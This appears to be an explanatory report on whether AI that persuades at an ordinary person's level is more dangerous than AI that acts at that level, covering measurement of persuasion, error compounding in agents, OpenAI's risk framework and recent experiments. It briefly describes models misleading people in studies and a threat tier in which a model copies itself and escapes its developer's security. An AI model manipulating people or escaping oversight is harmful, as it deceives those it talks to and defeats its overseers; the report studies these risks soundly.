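# Why AI that persuades like an ordinary person may matter more than AI that acts like one

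## What does it mean to match an ordinary person at persuading or at acting?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can influence the world in two ways. They can talk to people, who may then think or act differently. They can also act directly, such as by browsing websites, writing and running software, filling in forms and sending payments. Researchers and governments worry about the misuse of both abilities. One argument is that talking becomes dangerous at a lower level of skill than acting, because a model that talks only as well as an average person can still talk to millions of people at once. Judging this argument requires terms from psychology, political science and AI testing, a few of which are easy to misread.

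### Persuasion and agency

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does through communication, whether or not the claims made are true. A fitness coach who talks a client into a third session a week has persuaded that client. Persuasion can be rational, offering evidence and reasons that the person can weigh and reject, or manipulative, bypassing the person's judgement by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The two are hard to separate in practice. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body.

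Agency means carrying out a task of many steps in the world with little supervision, using things like software, accounts or money. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses the everyday example of arranging an overseas holiday. This requires breaking the goal into parts, making a plan and working through it. The steps include finding flights that fit the hotel dates, paying for both, and starting again if the hotel is full.

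Computer scientists have never agreed on a definition of an AI agent. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses a loose set of criteria, including that the system can reach a goal without precise instructions, that its actions affect the world with little or no human mediation, and that it acts as if pursuing an objective. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven earlier definitions and found that all of them were concerned with autonomy, by which they mean the ability to work out and execute a sequence of actions without step-by-step guidance. Agency therefore depends partly on how much supervision a system needs. A system that picks excellent hotels but needs a person to approve every click has little agency, even though its skill is useful.

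Persuading and acting overlap slightly. Someone arranging a holiday may have to persuade a hotel to give a refund, and someone running a campaign needs working accounts and a list of phone numbers.

### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

Asking people whether a message convinced them is a poor way to measure persuasion. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, note that how persuasive a message seems rarely corresponds to how much it changes people's attitudes, and they criticize OpenAI for basing its assessment of one model mainly on raters' impressions. It is better to measure attitudes before and after, and to compare the change with that in people who had no contact with the persuader.

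Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested AI persuasion on 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant received one political issue at random and rated their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100. The average of the three ratings was the measure of their attitude. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to a treatment group, which had a text conversation with an AI model instructed to argue for a particular stance, or a control group, which had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone rated the same statements again.

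The persuasive effect is the average change among people who met the persuader (the treatment group) minus the average change in the control group. Suppose the treatment group's average goes from 47 to 56 and the control group's from 47 to 49. The effect is 9 − 2 = 7 points. Without a control group, the researchers would have reported 9 points, including 2 that the persuader didn't cause. People also change their answers for other reasons, such as having had to think about the question the first time. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average. If participants could choose their group, people who enjoy arguing with chatbots would be more likely to join the treatment group, and researchers couldn't tell whether the conversation or this difference between the groups had caused the result.

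The same design works for behaviour. Researchers can offer participants a small bonus and compare how much of it each group gives to charity. They can also ask again weeks or months later, since an effect measured five minutes after a conversation may not last.

What a persuasion study measures depends on what its control group did. In one of their experiments, Chen and colleagues showed the control group a video on an unrelated subject. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had the control group read cards that argued for one side. Their results therefore measure how much more a chatbot influences people than one-sided cards do, which is a harder test than beating an irrelevant video, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable.

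### Why five points is not five per cent of people

The result of such an experiment is measured in points on an attitude scale, not as a share of people. The two are easy to confuse, especially since Hackenburg and colleagues write their effects as "pp", for percentage points, which in election reporting usually means a share of voters.

In this invented example, five people rate a proposal to close their town's high street to cars. Anyone whose rating is above 50 counts as a supporter. A control group's ratings stay the same, so the whole change in the five people's ratings counts as the persuasive effect. The last three columns show three possible sets of ratings for the same people after a conversation.

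| | Before | Everyone drifts | Supporters harden | Waverers cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Bilal | 40 | 45 | 40 | 55 |
| Carla | 48 | 53 | 48 | 58 |
| Dev | 60 | 65 | 75 | 60 |
| Ewa | 80 | 85 | 90 | 80 |
| **Average** | 49.6 | 54.6 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| **Supporters** | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| **Changed sides** | | 20% | 0% | 40% |

A researcher would report a 5-point effect in all three cases, but the share of people who changed sides ranges from zero to two in five.

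The difference comes from where people stand beforehand and which of them move. If everybody moves up by 5 points, only those who started within 5 points below the dividing line change sides. They make up 5% of the audience only if attitudes are spread evenly along the whole scale. On a polarised question, most people sit near the ends, so a 5-point shift converts almost nobody. The same shift could convert many people on a question that few have thought about, if a large group starts around 48. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, compares a shift of about 10 points to someone who walks into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talks to the barman, and leaves lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine.

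Some researchers report both kinds of number. Akbulut and colleagues count a "flip in belief", where someone crosses the midpoint to the persuader's side, separately from a belief that merely grows stronger. Only people who start on the opposite side can flip. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot moved average attitudes by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and that the share of people supporting one of the policies behind that average rose by about 13 percentage points. Calculating the second figure from the first would require the individual answers. Any calculation of what it costs to win a supporter therefore has to use the share, not just the average.

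### What a human baseline leaves out

Lay level means the performance of an average adult without special training in the task. To measure it, researchers need a human baseline, meaning scores from people who did the same task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people, recommends testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. The system's score is then the percentage of the sample that it outperforms. A system at about the 50th percentile is at lay level for that task.

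A lot depends on who is in the sample. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) traces part of the contradiction between headlines about machines and humans to exactly this: swap the people, or the test, and "human level" moves. For persuasion the choice is easy to see in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a later set of experiments with the same lead author. The human persuaders included 132 ordinary UK adults from an online survey platform, at £12 an hour, and 19 professional canvassers, at £140 an hour. (The AI systems beat both groups, so lay level is a threshold in an argument and no longer a description of the best models.)

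The 132 ordinary adults are about as good a lay baseline for persuasion as anyone has, but the baseline covers only persuading a stranger by text. The same people might do much better with a sister or a colleague over lunch. The researchers caution that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

A percentile also compares one attempt by a machine with one attempt by a person. It doesn't measure how many such people are available, what they cost, how fast they work or who has to supervise them. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this about speed, which they treat as a separate measurement. In their example, if one system takes six hours to book a flight and another takes a minute, most people would want the second, even if both book the same ticket.

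In the 2026 persuasion experiments, participants assigned to a human persuader were less likely to get a conversation at all, because a human had to be free. The researchers excluded sessions that never found a partner, which is the right choice for comparing skill. But it also means that the results don't reflect the shortage of human persuaders, which has always been a basic fact of persuasion between people.

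Test scores don't reflect the supervision an ordinary employee works under, which includes a manager, a contract and a reputation to lose. They also average over good and bad attempts. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same AI system can produce very different results when it repeats a task, particularly a complex one with several steps. Someone deciding whether to leave a system alone with a credit card cares less about its average score than about its reliability, the share of attempts in which it does the job without a damaging error.

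Two systems can both perform at lay level but have very different effects on the world. Imagine two that argue about a planning dispute exactly as well as the median adult. The first needs so much computing power that it can hold only one conversation at a time, at roughly a person's hourly wage, so it adds one more average arguer to a country that already has tens of millions. The second can hold a million conversations at once, and each extra conversation costs almost nothing. Both would get the same score on a test of persuasive skill. Systems that act can differ in a similar way. Of two that book holidays equally well, one might run overnight unsupervised, while the other needs its owner to check each payment and may not save the owner any time.

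### Receiving a message and accepting it

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller described opinion change as a two-step process. A person first receives a message, meaning that it reaches them and they take it in. They then accept or reject it, depending largely on whether it fits the values they already hold. People who follow politics closely receive many messages, but they also quickly notice which ones conflict with their views. People who know less might be easier to persuade, but many of them don't take the message in.

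Chen and colleagues use Zaller's account to criticise most research on AI persuasion for measuring only the second step. Researchers pay people to take part and put the chatbot on their screens. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, yet the conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. This is decent evidence that the chatbots held people's interest once they had started talking, but it doesn't show how many would have started without the fee.

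The missing step is exposure, which means that a person receives a message or conversation and pays attention to it. As a rough rule, the average change across a target audience equals the share of people exposed multiplied by the average persuasive effect among them. If one person in a hundred starts a conversation, and those who do shift by 5 points, the audience as a whole moves by 0.05 points. Doubling either the chatbot's persuasive effect or the number of people who talk to it would raise that to 0.1 points. The rule probably overstates the effect, because it assumes that people outside studies respond like paid volunteers, and those who would never opt into such a conversation may well be harder to persuade.

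Simon thinks being persuasive is the "easy" part and getting someone's attention is harder. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) concede that, across digital content, exposure varies far more than persuasiveness per exposure. An ordinary person already has some listeners, since friends and relatives will usually hear them out. A chatbot set up for a campaign starts with none, unlike the general-purpose chatbots that hundreds of millions of people already open every week.

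## Why would ordinary persuasion be dangerous when ordinary agency is not?

The argument that AI needs less skill to be dangerous as a talker than as an agent has no standard statement. Different writers hold different parts of it, some of them while arguing for something else. Put together, it has six premises:

1. AI persuades at lay level, so talking to it changes people's minds about as much as talking to an average adult does.
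2. Once the system exists, one more conversation costs almost nothing.
3. The effects of separate conversations add up to something that matters, such as an election result.
4. A failed conversation costs the persuader little.
5. An AI that acts at lay level replaces labour that is already plentiful, and it can't do harm that takes specialised skill.
6. Acting takes many steps and errors multiply along the way, so a system that is fairly reliable at each step can still be unreliable at the whole task.

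If the first four premises hold, enough copies of a modestly persuasive AI will have a lot of influence, while copies of a modestly skilled agent will achieve much less if the last two hold. The conclusion compares the two abilities only at the level of an average adult, so an AI that acts like an expert hacker or biologist could still be far more dangerous than any chatbot.

### Where the premises come from

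The worry about AI that talks without acting is older than ChatGPT. Kokotajlo (2020) asked in the subtitle of *Persuasion Tools* whether AI could take over "without AGI or agency", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most of the thinking that people do. His examples included a chatbot with millions of daily users, whose owners retrain it to promote an ideology, and a coach that reads a conversation and tells its human user what to say next. People would do the planning and acting. He thought such tools could improve well before AI became generally capable, and that even small improvements could matter a great deal.

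He labelled the essay speculation, though, and expected progress to be gradual and slow. He also expected defences to improve, so that society would get only somewhat worse at reasoning together. His essay supports the idea that persuasion might come before agency, but gives little support to the idea that AI that persuades like an ordinary person is already dangerous.

Beth Barnes came closest to the whole argument in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She thought a shortage of personal attention limits persuasion today. Friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than brief contact with strangers does, but no campaign can hire a friend for every voter. If people spent a lot of time with AI companions or assistants, AI could therefore have a very large effect on opinion without being superhuman at persuasion.

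Barnes also argued that persuasion might arrive before agency because it is easier to train. A persuasive conversation lasts minutes or hours and needs no planning beyond it, and developers can check the result by asking the person. Acting in the world over months takes long-term planning, and the feedback comes slowly. She calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour to hold 30 million ten-minute practice conversations with an AI.

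She gave a 30% chance that a persuasive AI companion would become technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, and a 15% chance for an AI that could get half of people to trust it over other sources after one open-ended conversation. She called these numbers "very made-up". She also guessed that persuasion as a separate problem was perhaps a tenth as serious as the standard fear that AI systems capable of planning will seek power against people's wishes. So the writer who came nearest to this argument considered agency the greater danger overall, though she meant agency at a much higher level of skill.

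Barnes also differs from the six premises on how the influence works. She doubted that brief conversations achieve much, noting that canvassing in the US seems to have small effects and that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. She feared the influence of an AI that spends many hours with each person, which she compared to having an opinionated and charismatic spouse. The six premises rely instead on a huge number of short conversations. Either account could be right without the other, and an experiment with ten-minute chats tests only the one based on short conversations.

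Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, put more weight on the number of people AI could reach. A celebrity in an advert reaches millions of people but can't speak to each of them personally, whereas a canvasser can, but only to a few dozen a day. AI would be able to speak personally to millions. They added that ideas normally spread when some people persuade others, who persuade others in turn, but a system that spoke to millions of people directly could skip this process and change mass opinion quickly, perhaps before political institutions could respond. This is a strong form of the third premise, and they offered it as a possibility, not as something anyone had observed.

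In *Sophistry on steroids?*, the philosopher Robin McKenna (2025) accepts that AI is roughly as persuasive as people and doubts that it will ever be much more so. He still worries about the quantity of AI persuasion and who controls it. A few powerful actors could end up supplying most of the arguments people use to discuss politics and morals. This worry needs fewer premises than the others, because if two companies wrote most of the arguments in a public debate, that might be a problem even if every argument was honest and few people changed sides.

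The best-known forecast in this area came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who posted on 25 October 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reproduces the post and argues that AI persuasion has so far had little effect outside experiments. Altman agreed that persuasion comes first, but his forecast was about exceptional skill. A superhuman persuader could be dangerous with a single listener, such as a general or a bank director, whereas a lay-level persuader is dangerous only in large numbers. Evidence against mass persuasion therefore counts much more against the six premises than against Altman's forecast.

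### Conversations add up and steps multiply

Two formulas show why talking and acting might scale so differently. For a campaign of conversations, the total effect is roughly:

> lasting change = contacts × share who engage × average effect × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a campaign sends a text message to 10 million people, and 2% of them reply and have a proper conversation with a chatbot. That makes 200,000 conversations. A person holding 20 conversations a day would need 40 working years to get through them. If each conversation shifts attitudes by 5 points on average and 40% of the shift survives until polling day, the total is 200,000 × 5 × 0.4 = 400,000 points, or 0.04 points for each of the 10 million people who got the message. (All these numbers are invented.)

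Now suppose that 5% of the conversations fail because the chatbot talks nonsense. The total falls by 5%, from 400,000 to 380,000. Even if each failure annoyed the person enough to shift them 5 points the wrong way, the campaign would lose only 10%. The other 190,000 people never hear about the failures.

A task with many steps works differently if every step has to succeed. When each step succeeds with probability *q* and there are *k* steps, the chance of finishing is:

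> chance of success = *q* × *q* × … × *q* = *q*^*k*

With *q* = 0.95, an agent finishes 36% of 20-step tasks and only 8% of 50-step tasks. A 5% failure rate has little effect on the campaign, but it causes most of the long tasks to fail.

| Reliability of each step | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% |

The table also shows that small gains in reliability can quickly remove this protection. Raising the reliability of each step from 95% to 99% makes an agent about eight times as likely to complete a 50-step task. In the campaign formula, the same proportional improvement in any one factor would raise the total by only about 4%.

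Multiplying errors don't by themselves make an agent harmless, either. Someone who runs a million 50-step attempts at a success rate of about 8% gets about 77,000 successes. If failures have no other consequences, the only penalty is paying for 13 attempts per success instead of one. The errors matter much more when a failed attempt loses money, alerts a bank or gets an account closed, or when a person has to check which attempts worked. The sixth premise therefore also requires the assumption that failed actions have serious consequences for whoever runs the agent. Writers on AI persuasion mostly leave the matching assumption, that failed conversations have few consequences, unstated, perhaps because it seems obvious. It holds when a voter stops replying, but less well in a covert operation, where one suspicious listener can expose the whole network.

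The 5% figure for conversations also depends on failures being independent. A million copies of one chatbot share the same weaknesses and often the same phone numbers or accounts. If a phone company blocks the campaign's messages, all the conversations fail at once. The campaign formula also multiplies its factors, so a single factor close to zero, such as the share of people who engage, brings the whole result close to zero.

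Real agents may not follow the second formula. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a version of it in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grew by a fixed length. This model implies that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had found a bigger gap, with the 80% tasks only a sixth to a quarter as long. Agents therefore fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant failure rate predicts.

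By 2026 Ord had concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates at different task lengths can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent is 99% reliable per step on half its tasks and 90% reliable on the other half. It appears to fail at about 3.7% of steps over the first 20 steps, and at only about 1.4% over the next 30. The apparent rate falls because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks, leaving mainly easy ones, and not because it has become more reliable.

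Running the same task repeatedly can help separate the two explanations. Zhao analyzes repeated runs and finds no clear evidence that the risk falls during a task, but the analysis relies on assumptions the data can't verify. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a risk that grows during the task.

For the argument about ordinary agency, the mix of easy and hard tasks may matter more than the exact curve. In the invented example, the agent finishes 31% of all 50-step tasks but 61% of the easy ones. Anyone who wants to misuse an agent can choose the tasks it is good at, so an average over all tasks may make it look safer than it is.

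### Plentiful labour and scarce conversations

The premise about plentiful labour seems at first to undermine the others. Ordinary people can both work and talk, so talkers are as plentiful as workers. If a million more average workers would add little to the world, it isn't obvious why a million more average talkers would add much.

One reason is that people already pay for most of the ordinary work they want done, but not for most of the conversations they want to have. A firm that needs a form filled in will usually pay someone to do it, because the form is worth more than the wage. But if a conversation with one voter is worth 50p to a campaign, and costs £6 with a human canvasser and 5p with an AI, the campaign will pay only for the AI. Cheap AI therefore mostly gets the same forms filled in for less money, but it creates millions of conversations that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

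This answer works only if few harmful tasks have the same economics as the conversation. In *Machines of ruthless efficiency*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini gives a reason to doubt that. He expects AI to enable large-scale phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving something away) and surveillance, because it costs so much less than paying human attackers. Reading a stranger's messages takes no special skill, but hardly anyone would pay people to read the messages of a million strangers. Of the six premises, the one about plentiful labour looks the most vulnerable, since the argument that AI makes persuasion dangerous by lowering its price also applies to some kinds of action.

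### How OpenAI compared talking and acting with people

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, its December 2023 plan for handling catastrophic risks, is a rare case of an AI company grading both abilities against human benchmarks. The framework tracked four areas, including persuasion and autonomy (roughly what this report calls agency). It graded each area from low to critical, though OpenAI called the thresholds speculative.

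| Level | Persuasion | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article | Takes single actions on explicit instruction |
| Medium | As persuasive as a newspaper opinion piece, or a one-to-one conversation with a typical, randomly chosen person | Reliably completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, for example by doing a job on the freelance marketplace Fiverr; or does well-specified coding tasks in a small practice project |
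| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Does new, open-ended work on a company's real machine-learning code that would be a significant step towards AI improving itself |
| Critical | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Survives and copies itself without much human help, escapes its developer's security, or does AI research fully autonomously |

Both abilities reach an ordinary person's level at the medium rating. (The Fiverr job is perhaps slightly above that level, since people go there to sell skills.) OpenAI's rule allowed it to release models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. So in 2023 it did not treat ordinary persuasion or ordinary agency as a reason to hold a model back, a policy different from the one the six premises support.

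OpenAI's reasons for each level fit the argument better. It wrote that low-quality articles are already common and have little impact, so making them cheaper changes almost nothing. It said strong persuasion, such as in a one-to-one conversation, is rare and takes a lot of human effort. A model with medium persuasion could therefore affect politics, marketing and scams much as hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce" would. OpenAI named no particular harm from medium autonomy, and described only what tasks at that level show about a model's programming and error handling. Its explanation for high autonomy is about speeding up AI research, which few people can do.

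Yet a medium-level agent is also well described as a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce. OpenAI didn't explain why such a workforce should be more worrying when it talks than when it acts, though its introduction to autonomy mentioned large-scale misuse. Its persuasion levels also grade one piece of content at a time. A model that could hold a million ordinary conversations would still score medium, even though those conversations might together have as much effect as one national campaigner.

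### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*. The new version covers only risks of severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 definition of catastrophe was similar, so this threshold can't by itself explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion. The more important change was the addition of five criteria for tracking a risk. The route to harm must be plausible, the ability behind it must be measurable, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

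OpenAI said that persuasion doesn't fit its criteria but didn't specify which ones. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would rely on its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

The most likely obstacles are severity and immediacy. Small shifts in opinion accumulate over months, people can change their minds back, and it would be hard to attribute a definite number of deaths to them. The "net new" test should be easier to pass, since the second premise describes conversations at a scale and price that nobody could manage in 2021. OpenAI's decision therefore shows that mass persuasion fits badly into a system built for sudden disasters, not that conversations are expensive or that their effects fail to add up.

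The difficulty of measuring persuasion may also have contributed to OpenAI's change. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an anonymous AI safety researcher said the change was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than weapons or cyberattacks. In the same article, Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution objected that it ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states.

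The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to respond but thought that this didn't excuse OpenAI. He cited the old critical level, at which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. That is a good reason to keep watching for superhuman persuasion, but it doesn't address ordinary persuasion. OpenAI would have dropped the comparison with a typical person anyway, because it abolished the low and medium levels for every risk, which it said had played no part in how it ran the framework.

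OpenAI split up its autonomy category. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked risk and moved long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for long periods) and the ability to survive and replicate to a list for further research. Self-improvement now counts as high when a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI therefore still measures agency against a skilled professional, as the premise about plentiful labour would suggest. Persuasion remains only as a means of carrying out other actions, because the definition of long-range autonomy includes tricking people when an attack requires it.

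New laws in California and the EU have since obliged OpenAI to address persuasion again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four major risks, and includes influence operations and election interference in it. The framework sets graded tiers for the other three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and suggests that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. The tiers for loss of control compare models with expert humans, but OpenAI no longer has a human benchmark for persuasion.

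### Which premises can evidence settle?

The first two premises are empirical: experiments can test whether AI persuades as well as an ordinary person, and prices and campaign budgets can show what one more conversation costs. The claim that failed conversations do little harm is also empirical, although the answer will differ between a charity's chatbot and a foreign intelligence service's. It also depends on whether we count harm to the person being persuaded, since a bad conversation may hurt them even if the persuader loses nothing.

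Whether the small effects of persuasion add up is partly a conceptual question, because the answer depends on the harm in question. An election adds up small changes by design, because the side with more votes wins. Other outcomes have no such mechanism. If ten thousand people each become slightly more willing to join a riot, there may still be no riot. Researchers can measure how long a change in attitudes lasts and whether a rival campaign cancels it, but someone has to specify the harm first.

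By definition, an agent with a layperson's skills can't cause harm that requires specialist training. Whether plentiful, unspecialised labour becomes dangerous when it gets much cheaper is an empirical question that the definition doesn't settle. If every step of a task must succeed and the steps fail independently, the chance of completing the task is the product of the chances of completing each step. Whether real tasks have that structure, and whether an agent can notice a mistake and go back, also need to be tested.

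Comparing persuasion with agency at lay level also involves a choice, because talking and booking holidays aren't measured on the same scale. A single system may not reach lay level at both at the same time. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the best models are already more persuasive than ordinary people in text conversations, which only strengthens the first premise. But once an agent passes lay level, the premise about plentiful labour no longer applies to it, and each gain in reliability weakens the premise about multiplying errors. The contrast between harmless agents and dangerous persuaders can therefore hold only while agents stay at lay level.

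## Is AI as persuasive as an ordinary person?

The premise that AI persuades like an ordinary person requires only that a chatbot match the average adult. Until 2025, researchers found that the two were roughly equally persuasive. Larger experiments since then have found AI much more persuasive in text conversations, and they give a fairly good idea of why.

### The early studies found a draw

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared persuasion by language models with persuasion by humans. The studies had 17,422 participants in total and produced 12 comparisons, using models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

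Each study had its own scale, so the researchers converted every result to a common measure called Hedges' *g*. Apart from a small correction for studies with few participants, it is:

> *g* = (average with AI − average with humans) ÷ standard deviation

The pooled *g* was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from −0.048 to 0.093. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. If it were 25 points on a 0–100 scale, AI would have moved people half a point more than humans did, and the interval would run from 1.2 points less to 2.3 points more. That range is narrow enough to be evidence that AI and humans are nearly equally persuasive, not just a failure to find a difference.

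The 12 results are inconsistent, and about 76% of the variation between them is more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the choice of model, the subject, or the format (a conversation or a single message) explained the differences. No factor made a significant difference by itself, but together the three accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. In that combined analysis, conversations did much better than single messages.

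Hölbling and colleagues warn that this last result may come from overfitting, in which a formula with too many parts matches the quirks of a few data points. The warning looks justified, because the same formula implies that GPT-3 is more persuasive than its successor, GPT-4. It is also hard to separate the effect of the model from that of the format, because all five GPT-3 results came from single messages and all three Claude results came from conversations.

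The human side also varied, including paid crowd workers, campaign adverts and a public health authority's vaccine messages, so this isn't really a draw with the average adult. Two of the 12 results measured only how persuasive readers found a message.

### Live contests with ordinary people

Two of the seven studies compared a model with ordinary people in live text conversations. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people took part in ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

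Without personal information about the participant, GPT-4 did about as well as a human opponent. With it, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side were 81% higher than in an ordinary debate between two people. This is a smaller advantage than it sounds, because it means that when one of the two opponents was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time. The confidence interval for the 81% figure was also wide, from 26% to 161%. Human opponents who had the same personal information did no better than those without it.

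The article originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal information than without. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in an *Author Correction* (2026) that this was a calculation error. The corrected *p*-value rose from 0.04 to 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. GPT-4 with personal information still beat humans, but the experiment can't show that the information was the reason.

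In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), quiz takers answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. During the quiz, a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatted with them and argued for an answer that the software had picked at random, right or wrong. Human persuaders also earned money for success.

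Quiz takers chose an answer 67.5% of the time when Claude argued for it and 59.9% of the time when a human did. Someone who ignored the chat would have picked that answer about half the time, so Claude raised the rate by about 17.5 points and humans by about 10. Claude was better than humans at both helping and misleading. Accuracy was 70% among people who took the quiz alone, 82% when Claude argued for the right answer, and 55% when Claude argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, the last two figures were 78% and 62%.

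Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and fell by about 1 point with each question, while the humans' success rate stayed level. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude was arguing for the wrong answer. After quiz takers saw through such an attempt, staying at least 80% sure of the correct answer, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Seeing through a human persuader made no measurable difference. A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, found a similar decline and no significant overall lead over humans, although it reused the human results from the first experiment.

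This decline is a problem for Barnes's version of the argument, in which an AI gains influence by spending hundreds of hours with the same person. Ten quiz questions are very different from a long relationship, but the results suggest that people stop trusting an AI once they catch it misleading them. The decline matters less to a campaign that talks to each voter once, about questions where a bad argument is harder to spot than a wrong quiz answer.

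### Newer models beat campaign adverts

An earlier study by Chen, Kalla and others found that chatbots and campaign adverts were about equally persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) repeated the comparison with seven newer models and 19,145 participants in two experiments. In August 2025 they randomly assigned some participants to chat with a model, watch a political advert of 30 to 60 seconds, or watch an unrelated video. The topic was whether immigrants living in the US illegally should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. The chatbots raised the share in favour by 20 percentage points, and the advert raised it by 13.5.

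On a second issue, the minimum wage, the chatbots shifted opinion by about 14 percentage points. Because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the advert, so the researchers used their earlier study to estimate that the advert would have shifted opinion by about 6 points.

In November 2025, researchers tested four models on people who initially disagreed with the position the model argued for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted support by 19 percentage points on average, GPT-5 by 16, Gemini 3 by 15 and Grok 4 by 12. All four were more persuasive when arguing for the position Democrats usually hold. The researchers can't tell whether the difference comes from the models, the two issues or the people on each side.

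Models went from being as persuasive as adverts to being more persuasive in about a year. Adverts are a useful yardstick because campaigns already pay for them, but watching a minute of video isn't equivalent to a seven-turn conversation, and an advert isn't an ordinary person.

### The 2026 experiments with amateurs and experts

The best evidence on whether AI is as persuasive as an ordinary person comes from the 2026 experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. They collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. The three experiments on attitudes measured persuasive effects in the same way as the team's 2025 experiments. Participants chatted by text with an AI or human persuader about a UK policy proposal for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human. A control group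 chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political subject.

The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini instructed to argue mainly by providing information. The human persuaders ranged from people with no preparation to world champion debaters.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 UK adults with no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
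| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the top performers in a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI's own effect was therefore about 13 points, nearly three times that of the random laypeople. All four leads are far too large to be due to chance.

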